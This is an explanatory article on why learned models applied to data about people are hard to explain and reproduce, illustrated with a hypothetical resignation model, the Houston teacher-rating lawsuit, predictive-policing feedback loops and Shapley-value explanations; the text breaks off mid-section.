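# Loss of explainability and reproducibility when organisations apply machine learning to social data

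## What does it mean to explain or reproduce the result of a learned model?

In machine learning, a computer fits a rule, called a learned model, to past examples and then applies it to new cases. Employers, police forces, universities, lenders and welfare agencies use learned models on social data, which is data about people, their behaviour, their relationships and their words. Examples include personnel files, survey answers, case notes and messages. Often the model gives each person a score, such as the chance that a borrower will stop paying, and a staff member acts on it.

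As data and models grow more complex, organisations tend to find it harder to say why a person got a certain result (a loss of explainability) and to get the same result a second time (a loss of reproducibility). A clerk who added up points on a paper form could do both with little extra effort, as long as the form was kept.

### Training and testing a model that predicts resignations

A hypothetical logistics company with 5,000 staff wants to know who is likely to resign in the next twelve months, so that managers can speak to those people first. Its analysts pull the personnel record of everyone on the payroll on 1 January 2024 and note who had resigned by the end of that year. Each input, such as years of service, is a feature, and the recorded outcome, resigned or stayed, is the label. *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (Schenk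 and Kern, 2024) describes training as finding a function f that turns p features into a predicted label, ŷ = f(x₁, …, xₚ), for people whose outcome nobody knows yet.

The company starts small. Its analysts pick five facts, and a computer chooses whole-number points for each, so that the totals separate past leavers from past stayers as well as possible:

- under two years of service: 2 points
- turned down for an internal post in the past year: 2 points
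- no pay rise in the past 18 months: 1 point
- a new line manager in the past year: 1 point
- a commute of more than an hour: 1 point

Anyone with 4 points or more goes on the managers' list. A route planner with twenty months' service, no recorded pay rise and a new manager scores 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, so they go on the list.

The company then fits a larger model to data on the same people, using 3,000 features from pay history, badge times, shift swaps, survey answers and word counts in work messages. The model averages the predictions of 500 decision trees. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction. Each tree here has 63 questions in six layers, and the prediction for any one person uses six of them. A model like this can find combinations that no analyst thought to write down, such as a long commute that matters only for people on early shifts. It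 now gives the route planner a score of 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1.

To find out how well either model works, the analysts fit it to 4,000 of the records and hold back the other 1,000 for evaluation. They can't use the error on the training records, because it is systematically too low. With 3,000 features and 4,000 people, some feature will correlate with resignations by chance (perhaps everyone who used a certain side door in March happened to leave), and a flexible model will fit that coincidence. Statisticians call this overfitting. The error on the 1,000 held-back records is a fair estimate of how the model will do on new people, provided there was no leakage, which is information in training or testing that the model would not have in real use.

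The test gives the company an error rate over 1,000 people, but it doesn't show whether 0.71 is right for the route planner or where that number came from.

### Explaining one result, a whole model, and the code

Explainability is the degree to which people can find out and understand why a system gave a particular result. *Transparency and explainability*, the UK Statistics Authority's guidance for researchers, uses the term for techniques that people can adequately "understand, trust and manage". That seems too broad, since people can trust a system they don't understand. The guidance is more useful where it treats explainability as a sliding scale, with no clear line between "black box" models and explainable ones. The international standards body ISO (2025) ties explainability to the objectives of different stakeholders. This fits the resignation example fairly well, because the route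 planner, the planner's manager and an outside auditor need different things from an explanation.

Explaining one result is a different task from explaining a whole model. For the points score, a single sheet of paper is enough for both, because anyone can read the five lines and see which three applied to the planner. For the 500 trees, tracing the planner's 0.71 means following 3,000 answers (six in each tree), and reading the whole model means reading 31,500 questions. An analyst might establish that pay history matters most across the workforce and still have no idea why this planner scored high. A good explanation of the planner's score may also be no help in explaining a night-shift driver's. In practice, analysts rely on post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model has given its result.

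Explaining the score also differs from explaining the person's behaviour. The UK Statistics Authority warns that most machine-learning predictions are not causal. The planner's score may be high because the planner did not get a pay rise, while the actual reason for leaving, if there is one, is a partner's new job in another city.

Publishing the code does little to explain a result. The program that trains the 500 trees is generic, and the same few hundred lines could also predict loan defaults. Everything specific to resignations is in the 31,500 fitted questions, and receiving all of them would hardly help an employee. In a European case, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically assessed the customer's credit standing. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release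 on the judgment, states that merely communicating an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. The customer must be able to understand which personal data were used in the decision and how. The judges suggested that it could be appropriate to say how far different data would have changed the result. Under the points score, the route planner could be told in one sentence that with a pay rise on record they would have had 3 points and stayed off the list.

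### Three sources of opacity

A system is opaque when people cannot see or understand how it reaches its results. Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the Machine 'Thinks'* traced opacity to secrecy, lack of technical training, and the scale and workings of the model itself. Later writers still build on this three-part division.

Companies and states keep some systems secret on purpose. *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) says they may do so to protect intellectual property, and *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) adds that concealment also allows knowing deception. If the logistics company had bought its model from a vendor who kept the workings confidential, its own analysts wouldn't know how the model worked either.

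Lack of technical training is a more ordinary obstacle. Most personnel managers can't read code, and neither can most of the people whom the models score.

Even when the code is open and the reader is competent, a model can be too large to understand. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* describes a mismatch between mathematical optimisation over a very large number of dimensions and the kind of reasoning that people can do. The company's best analyst understands what a decision tree is and could check any one of the 31,500 questions, but can't hold them all in mind and see why they add up to 0.71. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) makes the same observation about people who are competent in principle but in practice can't follow so many connections and weights. Opacity therefore depends partly on the user, so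 the same model can be clear to one person and opaque to another.

Keeping the sources apart matters because each needs its own remedy, an idea that *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) takes from Burrell and applies to AI governance. Teaching the personnel department statistics does not remove a vendor's confidentiality clause, and removing the clause still leaves the 31,500 questions. To address a lack of training, *The Tyranny of Data?* proposes better education in computational thinking and independent experts to advise the people affected.

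The proposals differ in how much they would change. *The Tyranny of Data?* proposes replacing the model with one simple enough for a person to follow the whole calculation, even though accuracy might drop. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* proposes keeping the model and equipping the system to give explanations. The first approach depends on how much accuracy a simple model loses, and the second on whether the added explanations are faithful to the model.

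Burrell's list may not be complete. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of opacity. The "shallow" kind comes from power structures, the "standard" kind comes from the processing method, and the "deep" kind concerns what information the data hold once new methods or additional data arrive. The logistics company, for example, can list its badge records, but it probably can't say what someone could infer from them in five years.

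### Reproducibility, replicability and robustness

Getting "the same result again" can mean at least three things, depending on what stays fixed.

Reproducibility means obtaining the same result from the same data, code and model. *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), a report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, gives nearly the same definition but also requires the same conditions of analysis. An auditor at the logistics company tests reproducibility by running the saved model on the planner's saved record and checking that the result is again 0.71.

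Replicability means reaching a similar finding with new data and the same method. The company tests it by repeating the whole exercise on the people on the payroll a year later and checking whether short service and failed internal applications also predict their resignations.

Robustness means reaching a similar finding from the same data when the analysis uses other reasonable choices. For example, a second analyst takes the 2024 records, treats blank survey answers differently, replaces the trees with another type of model, and checks whether the main predictors of resignation stay the same.

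Authors use "replicability" and "reproducibility" in opposite senses. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, use "replicability" when the data, code and model are the same and "reproducibility" when the data are new, and they note that other authorities swap the two. The ACM, the main learned society for computing, adopted one usage in 2016 for the badges it puts on published papers, then swapped the definitions to match other fields, as its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) records.

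| Who | Same data and materials | New data or independently made materials |
|---|---|---|
| National Academies | reproducibility | replicability |
| ACM, since 2020 | reproducibility | replicability |
| ACM, 2016 to 2020 | replicability | reproducibility |
| Timoneda and Vallejo Vera | replicability | reproducibility |

The usage in the top two rows seems to be more common, according to the Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025). The same nonprofit acknowledges that it once ran "reproducibility projects" that collected new data, and many people use "reproducibility" loosely for all three properties. Some cases fit none of the definitions. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) set out to repeat studies that used commercial language models (models trained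 on large amounts of text that read and write language). These repeats were neither reproductions nor replications in the ACM's sense, partly because the models were subject to change.

The distinctions would be pedantic if a result that passed one test usually passed the others. The best evidence on this comes from SCORE, a project in which 865 researchers checked published social and behavioural science, and which the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarises. When researchers reran the original analysis on the original data for 143 papers, 54% of the papers reproduced precisely and 74% at least approximately. For 100 papers, at least five independent analysts each chose their own reasonable analysis of the same data. Only 34% of these reanalyses matched the original result within a narrow margin, though 74% led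 to the same conclusion. With new data, 49% of 164 papers replicated. The three samples differed, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but an analysis that combined evidence from across the project found that the measures were only weakly related. (The papers date from 2009 to 2018, and presumably few of them relied on large learned models.)

Anyone who tests replicability also has to decide what counts as "similar". In the replication arm of SCORE, reported in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner and colleagues (2026) applied thirteen criteria of success and got replication rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The logistics company should ideally choose its criterion before it looks at the new year's resignations.

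### One property without the other

A company can rerun a model without understanding it, or understand it without being able to rerun it, as four versions of the resignation model show.

If the company saves the 500 trees, the software version and every employee's features on the day of scoring, the planner's score will be 0.71 every time it is recomputed. The result is then reproducible, but it remains unexplained because nobody can say why the score is 0.71. Many opaque models are reproducible in this way. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera point out that even some language models are essentially deterministic once the researcher fixes the computing environment and the seed, the number that starts the computer's random choices.

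Suppose the company uses the five-line points score but refits the points every month, keeps no old versions, and overwrites its personnel database every night. In March the planner's manager could explain exactly, from the five lines, why the planner had 4 points, but by June nobody can reproduce that score.

If the company keeps dated copies of the points and the records, it can explain and reproduce the result. If it instead sends survey comments to an outside firm's language model for a risk rating, it can do neither, because the rating may vary from run to run and the firm may replace the model without notice.

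A company that has both may still be wrong every time. The National Academies illustrate this with an archery target where three arrows are clustered tightly, far from the bull's eye. If payroll files a certain kind of pay rise under the wrong code, the points score will reproducibly give an extra point to everyone who got that kind of rise.

### Correcting an error and defending a decision

That payroll mistake shows why both properties matter. The planner sees the line "no pay rise in the past 18 months: 1 point", knows it is false, and objects. Without the explanation, the planner would not have known what to dispute. The company then corrects the record, reruns the score and gets 3 points, which takes the planner off the list. If the score were not reproducible, the company couldn't tell how much of the change came from the correction and how much from a refitted model or some other altered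 input.

Both problems arose in the Houston Independent School District, which from 2011 to 2015 rated teachers partly with a statistical model from the software company SAS. The model compared the growth in their students' test scores with the state average. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. In *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District*, US magistrate judge Stephen Smith (2017) found that SAS treated its algorithms and software as trade secrets and withheld them even from the district, which never verified or audited the scores. The teachers' expert failed to replicate the scores, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher had.

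Correcting a known mistake was not much easier. The district told teachers that it could not recalculate one person's score alone. It would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change every other teacher's report. Because the scores had two decimal places, an error of one hundredth of a point could change a teacher's rating.

To decide whether the district could defend dismissals on this basis, Smith turned to a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests. The appeal court overturned the dismissals because the urine samples no longer existed and nobody could retest them, although the controllers had received a description of the laboratory's general methods and could question its director. Smith thought the teachers' argument was stronger in at least one respect, because a drug test is a routine way to detect a physical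 substance, whereas the SAS model was meant to measure something as intangible as effectiveness by a method that experts still disputed. Houston had likewise given its teachers an overview of the method and a guide to reading their reports, but Smith held that this was not enough when they could not verify their own scores.

The ruling came before any trial, and the two sides settled. According to *Federal Suit Settlement*, from the teachers' union AFT, the district agreed not to use the scores to dismiss a teacher while that teacher has no way to independently test or challenge the score.

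## What makes data about people hard to model?

Nobody can look up how effective a teacher is, and students' test scores are only a stand-in, so full access to the SAS code would not have settled the Houston teachers' complaint. Most organisations that score people face a version of this problem, along with several others. Features overlap, colleagues influence one another, behaviour changes over the years, and people react to their scores. Testing a model on held-back records can miss much of the damage these problems cause.

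### Standing in for what nobody can observe

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) use "construct" to mean a quality, such as effectiveness, that people can only infer from what they observe. A proxy is an observable quantity used in its place. An organisation that relies on a proxy should ask whether it is reliable, meaning that it gives similar results when nothing relevant has changed, and whether it has construct validity, meaning that it measures what it is meant to measure.

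Reliability is easier to check. Tim Clifford, a New York City teacher with more than 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next under a model of the same general type as Houston's. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. The UK's Universal Credit benefit system added up income over a rolling month, so someone who received a £1,000 salary on 30 March and another on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefit. The developers could have caught this error by moving the start of the month and checking whether the answer changed.

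Construct validity takes more judgement. Suppose the logistics company wants to concentrate on keeping its best staff, so it adds line managers' yearly performance ratings to its data. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of validity, which here lead to questions like these:

- Face validity: do the ratings look plausible to people who know the staff?
- Content validity: do they cover the whole job, or only the part that managers see?
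- Convergent validity: do they agree with a sound existing measure, such as a structured skills test?
- Discriminant validity: do they also track something irrelevant, such as how long the manager has known the person?
- Predictive validity: do they predict things that good performance should affect and that managers didn't use, such as repeat orders?
- Hypothesis validity: do they support well-founded claims about performance, for example that it improves during the first months in a job?
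- Consequential validity: what happens to staff and customers once the company acts on them?

Data about people may record an outcome only approximately, and some checks on a model don't reveal the error. COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores US defendants' risk of reoffending, defines reoffending as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years". That definition includes false arrests and leaves out every crime that led to no arrest. COMPAS scores would probably agree with those of other tools that also count arrests, but this agreement would be little evidence that the scores predict crime.

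Several US health care models chose patients for extra support by predicting the cost of their care, as a proxy for how much care they needed. Black patients had lower costs than white patients with similar needs, partly because they had less access to care. In one such model, only 18% of the selected patients were Black.

Proxies mainly harm explanation. The calculation may be transparent, and a rerun will give the same number, but an accurate account of a COMPAS score still explains only predicted arrest. Findings are also harder to replicate where the proxy works differently, such as at a depot where the manager gives everyone 4 out of 5. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) points out that collecting more data doesn't help, because the model just gets better at predicting the flawed target.

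### Features that overlap and combine

At the logistics company, years of service, pay grade, age and pension contributions tend to rise together. If two features were exact copies, so that x₁ = x₂, the formulas 2x₁, 2x₂ and x₁ + x₂ would give every employee the same score, and no amount of data on these people could show which feature matters. Real features only nearly coincide, so the computer can choose between them, but the choice may depend on a few records.

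Radford and Joseph (2020) note in *Theory In, Theory Out* that automatic feature selection methods often choose arbitrarily among correlated features. This makes a model's results harder to explain and reproduce. For example, a company might tell staff one year that short service drives resignations and, after refitting its model, that low pay grade does, even though the predictions have hardly changed.

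Features also interact, as the commute and early shifts did, so how much the commute counts depends on other features. Combinations also make overfitting more likely. A set of 3,000 features contains 4,498,500 pairs and about 4.5 billion triples, and some of those that fit by chance will look sensible enough for a manager to believe.

### People who influence one another

The standard test on held-back records assumes that each person is a separate piece of evidence. But people resign in clusters, because a popular supervisor leaves and takes others along, or a rival opens a warehouse next door. Suppose twelve people at one depot quit in the same spring, and a random split puts nine of them in the training data and three in the test data. A flexible model can identify the depot from its badge times and give all three a high score. These count as three correct predictions, although the model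 has learned nothing that would help at another depot.

*A Hierarchy of Limitations in Machine Learning* (Malik, 2020) shows that unmodelled dependence of this kind can make such tests overstate how well a model performs. The company could get a fairer estimate by testing the model on depots whose data was left out of training.

Dependence between records also means that a dataset contains less information than the same number of independent records would. If staff work in teams of ten and the correlation between teammates' outcomes is 0.1, the standard correction divides the number of records by 1 + 9 × 0.1, or 1.9. An estimate of the overall resignation rate from 5,000 such records is then about as precise as one from 2,600 independent records.

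Clustering in data about people mainly harms replicability, since a pattern that rests on a few clusters may disappear in the next year's data. It also makes outcomes somewhat harder to explain. The real reason an employee resigned may be in a colleague's file, so a list of the employee's own features would not reveal it.

### Behaviour and meanings that change

A model predicts well only if features still relate to outcomes as they did in the training data. Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023), in *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement*, tested whether this holds with data on 1,057 people from Chicago. They trained models on people born between 1979 and 1988 to predict arrest in early adulthood, then applied them to people born in the mid-1990s. The predicted probabilities were about right for the older group but too high for the younger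 group, by 89% with six classic risk factors and by 56% with 35 features. The overprediction appeared in every racial group that the researchers examined.

The ranking of individuals changed too. Montana and colleagues compared the quarter of younger people with the highest scores under the older group's model with the highest quarter under a model trained on the younger group itself. Across eight versions of the analysis, the two lists shared only 53% of their members on average. When the researchers stayed within the older group and changed only the method or the features, the overlap was 65% to 98%. (With so few people, some of the mismatch may be noise.)

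An organisation could easily overlook a failure like this. A common measure of ranking quality is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen person who was arrested above one who was not. For the 35-feature model, that chance fell only from 0.730 to 0.712, even though the model's predicted probabilities were far too high.

Change over time harms replicability most directly, but it also makes explanations outdated. Proxies make this worse because a fall in arrests, for example, could reflect better behaviour, different policing or both. Words are a particular problem because their meanings change. In a 2019 message, "remote" might have meant a distant depot, but two years later it probably meant working from home.

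### People who adapt to being scored

Sometimes a feature becomes less predictive within weeks. On 19 April 2023 the job site Freelancer.com gave some paying members a button that wrote a cover letter to fit the advertised job. Before that, employers were more likely to contact applicants whose letters closely matched the advertisement. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that the correlation between a letter's fit and employer contact fell by 52% after the tool was introduced. The decline began in the first month and extended to letters that people wrote without the tool. Employers relied more on reputation scores from past work, whose correlation with contact rose by 22%.

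The button may not account for the whole drop, because the language model GPT-4 had come out a month earlier. But *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), which measured fit differently on the same site, documented a similar decline. A hiring model trained that March would have been out of date by May.

People also adapt when they merely hear that a machine will judge them. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, ran twelve studies with 13,342 participants in total. In one, 513 people imagined applying to a college. Those who expected an AI assessor rated their approach to a task as more analytical than those who expected a human one (6.00 against 5.59 on a seven-point scale), apparently because they believed that AI values analysis over intuition. The shift is modest and concerns how people describe themselves, but it means that an applicant's answer partly reflects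 what they believe about the assessor.

When people adapt to a model, its results become harder to explain and reproduce, so being open about how the model works can make both problems worse. If the logistics company announces that word counts in messages affect the resignation score, staff have a reason to choose their words with the score in mind. Next year's scores would then be harder to interpret, even though the announcement would help people understand last year's.

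### Predictions that change what they predict

Adaptation is a special case of a wider phenomenon in which a prediction influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call such predictions performative. In their example, a bank charges a high interest rate to an applicant with a high predicted risk of default, and the higher payments make default more likely.

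Ordinary training assumes one fixed distribution of people and outcomes. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with D(θ), the distribution that results when an organisation uses the model with fitted numbers θ. They define the model's performative risk as its average error on the data that its own use brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Here Z is one person's features and outcome, and ℓ is the error. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it brought about would produce the same model.

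The resignation model may never become stable. Suppose 60% of people like the route planner leave if nobody steps in, 20% leave if their manager talks to them, and managers talk to anyone with a predicted chance of leaving of 50% or more. The first model predicts 60%, so the managers talk to them and 20% leave. After retraining on that year's data, the model predicts 20%, so the managers do nothing and 60% leave. If the company retrains every year on the latest year's data, the prediction keeps alternating between 60% and 20%. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) lists this kind of oscillation among the risks of retraining, along with underestimating risk after a successful intervention.

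*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the problem of predictions that change the outcome to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that published economic forecasts would invalidate themselves. In the 1950s, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied that some prediction will come true as long as the outcome responds to the prediction without jumps. For example, if managers gave employees steadily more attention as their predicted chance of leaving, p, rose, and the actual chance was 0.6 − 0.5p, then a prediction of 0.4 would come true. If managers instead acted only on predictions above a 50% cut-off, no single prediction would come true.

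Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges on a stable model when the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the error function meets certain conditions. Perdomo (2025) later proved, in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, that a forecaster who adds some randomness can always make predictions that match outcomes on average, even when people react abruptly, though these predictions may explain none of the variation in outcomes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data a stable model produces never give a reason to change it.

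When people act on a model's predictions, they can change the outcomes it predicts, which makes its results harder to explain as well as to reproduce. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) points out that organisations often see only the outcome under the decision they took. For example, suppose a model that predicts which employees will leave is retrained after managers have acted on its scores. A score of 20% then means that 20% of such employees leave if managers do what they did last year, so it would be wrong to read the score as a sign that those employees are content.

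### Feedback between patrols and crime records

Predictions can also influence the data that later appears to confirm them. Suppose a northern and a southern district each have 100 offences a year. The police record only the offences their patrols find, in proportion to the number of patrols they send to each district. For historical reasons, the north gets 60% of patrols and the south 40%.

| | Patrols, north : south | Actual offences | Recorded offences |
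|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 60 : 40 | 100 and 100 | 60 and 40 |
| Year 2, if patrols follow recorded shares | 60 : 40 | 100 and 100 | 60 and 40 |
| Year 2, if all patrols go to the higher count | 100 : 0 | 100 and 100 | 100 and 0 |

If patrols follow each area's share of recorded offences, the 60 to 40 split appears justified every year, as would an 80 to 20 split if the force had started there. If all patrols go to the area with the higher count, the north has 160 recorded offences after two years and the south has 40, and nothing that happens in the south can enter the data any more. In both cases, a new year's records will replicate the finding that the north has more crime, whether or not it is true. The explanation "we patrol the north because more offences are on record there" is accurate, but it is misleading because the records depend on where the police patrol.

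In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) analysed a probabilistic model in which an officer visits one of two areas each day, with a probability equal to that area's share of past recorded incidents. If the true crime rates are equal, the long-run share of visits is a random draw that depends on the starting records, so the system never learns that the areas are alike. If a visit finds crime 10% of the time in one area and 11% in the other, the officer eventually goes only to the second. Adding crimes that residents report weakens the effect but does not remove it.

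Ensign and colleagues also showed that correcting the inputs lets the system learn the true rates. In the two-district example, dividing each district's count by its share of patrols gives 60 / 0.6 = 100 and 40 / 0.4 = 100. This works only while both districts still get some patrols.

How far this happens in practice is less clear. *Societal Consequences of Biased Data in Predictive Policing* describes a simulation that used drug-crime records from Oakland, California. The model sent extra policing mainly to non-white and low-income areas, although health surveys suggested that drug use was no more common there than in richer, white neighbourhoods.

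The best field evidence on predictive policing shows no significant difference in the ethnic make-up of arrests between days when officers used a patrol map from an algorithm and days when they used one from a human analyst. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed an experiment in three divisions of the Los Angeles police, where the type of map was chosen at random each day. Arrests roughly doubled inside the mapped areas on algorithm days, but those areas also had more crime, and arrests per crime did not rise.

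This result is reassuring only about a narrow case. The algorithm used burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles, which police mostly learn about from victims, whereas the Oakland simulation used drug crimes. Brantingham and colleagues thought pessimism might be warranted for a system that used arrests. The experiment also compared the algorithm with analysts who may have had biases of their own, and it lasted less than eight months in each division, a short time for a feedback loop to build up.

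### Records that privacy rules remove

Privacy rules mostly harm reproducibility, since outsiders who can't get the data can't rerun the analysis. They can also make outcomes harder to explain. Hardt and Recht describe a prediction contest that used data from a long-running US study of families. Of its 12,942 variables, 2,358 had the same value for every family, mostly because of redactions for privacy and ethical reasons, so contestants could not have discovered whether any of those variables mattered.

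Deleting people's data can also make a model impossible to reproduce. *Soul of a new machine*, an article on learned models in public administration, notes that when people withdraw their data under European privacy law, a model trained on those data is still influenced by them. If thirty former employees had their records erased, the logistics company's saved trees would still give the planner a score of 0.71, but nobody could refit the trees from the original records. An auditor could therefore confirm the score but could not check how the model was produced.

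### Can a modeller do without social theory?

Radford and Joseph argue that technical fixes alone can't solve these problems and that social theory is also needed. They use the term to mean scientific definitions of things like class, race and family, together with what researchers have established about their causes and consequences. A model's accuracy doesn't show whether arrests are a good enough measure of crime. A model of who returns to prison needs features about people's conduct and about how police and courts decide whom to arrest and convict. If it lacks the features about police and courts, it may still predict well, and people may then read it as an account of criminal behaviour. Radford and Joseph also warn that analysts who interpret a model without theory tend to fall back on common sense and repeat familiar myths.

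Prediction can be useful without a theory of what causes the outcome. Hardt and Recht give the example of the astronomer Edmond Halley, who in 1693 used records of births and deaths in Breslau to work out what a life annuity should cost at each age. Halley had no theory of why people die when they do. Hardt and Recht conclude that "prediction requires no physics", and the life insurance industry developed on that basis.

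Halley's problem was unusually easy, though. Death is a clear outcome that needs no proxy, and the price of an annuity hardly affects when the buyer dies. Hardt and Recht say that machine learning works best where the past looks like the future.

Basing a model on theory does not guarantee that it measures or predicts crime accurately. COMPAS draws on several criminological theories but still counts arrests rather than crimes. In the Chicago study, the model that used only the six risk factors taken directly from earlier research on crime overpredicted the most.

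Malik's position seems about right. Machine learning with held-back data is very likely the right tool for testing a system that sorts cases into categories people have already settled on. It is a poor way to learn why people behave as they do. The logistics company could therefore train a model to route incoming messages to the right department without much theory, but it would need some theory to decide what might persuade the planner to stay.

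The same choice arises in US courts, where some reformers want models to predict which defendants will miss their hearing, so that judges can jail those at high risk. Hardt and Recht note that defendants often miss hearings because they lack transport or childcare or can't get time off work, and that a settlement in Harris County, Texas, addresses these causes directly. A judge who saw only a risk score could not tell from it whether paying a defendant's bus fare might be enough to get them to court.

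## Can anyone say why a complex model gave a person a certain score?

Software can now produce a ranked list of reasons for almost any prediction, so a judge who wants more than a risk score can usually get it. But the list depends on the analyst's choices, and two reasonable choices can give different reasons for the same person's score.

### Effects that belong to two features at once

Take a stripped-down resignation model with only two features: whether an employee has a long commute and whether their pay is low. It predicts these risks of resigning within a year:

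| | Normal pay | Low pay |
|---|---|---|
| Short commute | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Long commute | 15% | 40% |

Low pay makes no difference to the scores of people who live nearby, but it adds 25 percentage points for people with a long commute. A driver with low pay and a long commute gets a score of 40%. The table contains everything the model does, but it doesn't show how much of that 40% is due to pay, because most of the driver's extra risk appears only when both facts are present. Someone has to choose a rule for dividing that extra risk between pay and commute.

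The points score did not have this problem, because each line added the same number of points for everyone. Other linear models work the same way. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) explains that a feature's contribution in a linear model is its weight times the person's distance from the average, whatever the values of the other features. Larger models get part of their accuracy from letting a feature's contribution depend on the other features.

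The logistics company's large model averages 500 trees. With boosted trees, a common alternative, the computer fits one tree to the data, a second to the errors of the first, and so on, then adds up their outputs to get the score. The model stores what it has learned in the questions and in the number at the end of each branch. An interaction is stored as a branch with questions about both features, for example "is the commute over an hour?" and then "is pay below £26,000?". Another tree may include a question about pay with a different threshold, after a different first question. Every branch can be read, but the effect of pay is spread over hundreds of them.

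A neural network stores what it has learned as weights. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and, in a common design, passes the total on only if it is positive. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) tests explanations on a small network that takes 20 features through four layers and has about 112,000 weights. If one of those features were pay, no single weight would hold its effect on the score, because pay would feed into all 256 units of the first layer, mixed with the other 19 features. Whether pay changed a unit's output would depend on whether those other features had already pushed the total above zero.

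### Shapley values: averaging over every order

The most popular rule for dividing joint effects comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to share out a payoff among players who had earned it together, and a family of methods called SHAP applies the idea to features:

1. Choose a reference group, such as all staff, and take the model's average prediction for it.
2. Reveal the person's features one at a time, in some order. For features not yet revealed, use values from the reference group and average the predictions.
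3. Credit each feature with the change in the average prediction at the moment it is revealed.
4. Do this for every possible order and average the credits.

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, give the formula for the credit of feature i:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of features, S is a set of features that doesn't include i, and v(S) is the average prediction when only the features in S are known. The sum runs over every possible S. The fraction with factorials is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

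For the driver, suppose that a fifth of staff have a long commute and a fifth have low pay, with no link between the two. The average risk is then 10% when neither fact is known, 20% when only the long commute is known (0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 40), 14% when only the low pay is known, and 40% when both are. If the commute is added first, it raises the prediction by 10 points, from 10% to 20%. If it is added second, it raises the prediction by 26 points, from 14% to 40%. The commute's contribution is the average of these, 18 points. Pay adds 4 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its contribution is 12. The two contributions add up to the 30-point gap between the driver and the average employee.

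Part of the method's appeal is that the credits always add up to the gap. A feature that never changes the prediction gets no credit, and two features that contribute identically get the same credit. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that, once the analyst has settled what v means, Shapley values are the only additive division that meets a short list of such conditions. Exact calculation is slow because the number of feature sets doubles with every added feature, reaching more than 900 digits for 3,000 features. Software therefore samples some of the sets or uses the structure of tree models.

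None of those conditions settles which reference group to use. Here are the driver's reasons with three different ones:

| Compared with | Average risk in that group | Credit to commute | Credit to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| all staff | 10% | 18 points | 12 points |
| staff with a long commute | 20% | 0 points | 20 points |
| staff on low pay | 14% | 26 points | 0 points |

The driver and the model are the same in every row. A manager at a remote depot, where everyone commutes for over an hour, might reasonably use the second row and would then see pay as the only reason for the score.

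Lenders face this choice when they tell applicants why they were turned down. Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed picking the reasons with a Shapley method that compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. Their example used a favourable profile, set at the 75th percentile of each predictor. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue for a reference close to the approval cut-off. That seems right, because applicants want to know where they fell short of approval, which may not be where they differ most from an excellent borrower.

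Splitting a joint effect between factors can also leave the most useful reason off the list. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk by 4 units on the model's internal scale, but only in combination. Missed payments add 3 units on their own, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley rule assigns 2 units to each of the two interacting factors, so a letter with room for two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the credit-use figure alone would lower the risk by 4 units, more than correcting either listed factor. If the lender had that figure wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

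### What it means for a feature to be unknown

Step 2 above also requires choosing how to fill the gaps in a record, because a model can't run with values missing. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compare eight definitions of an absent feature. Some replace it with a fixed value, such as zero or the average, while others use values drawn from other people's records.

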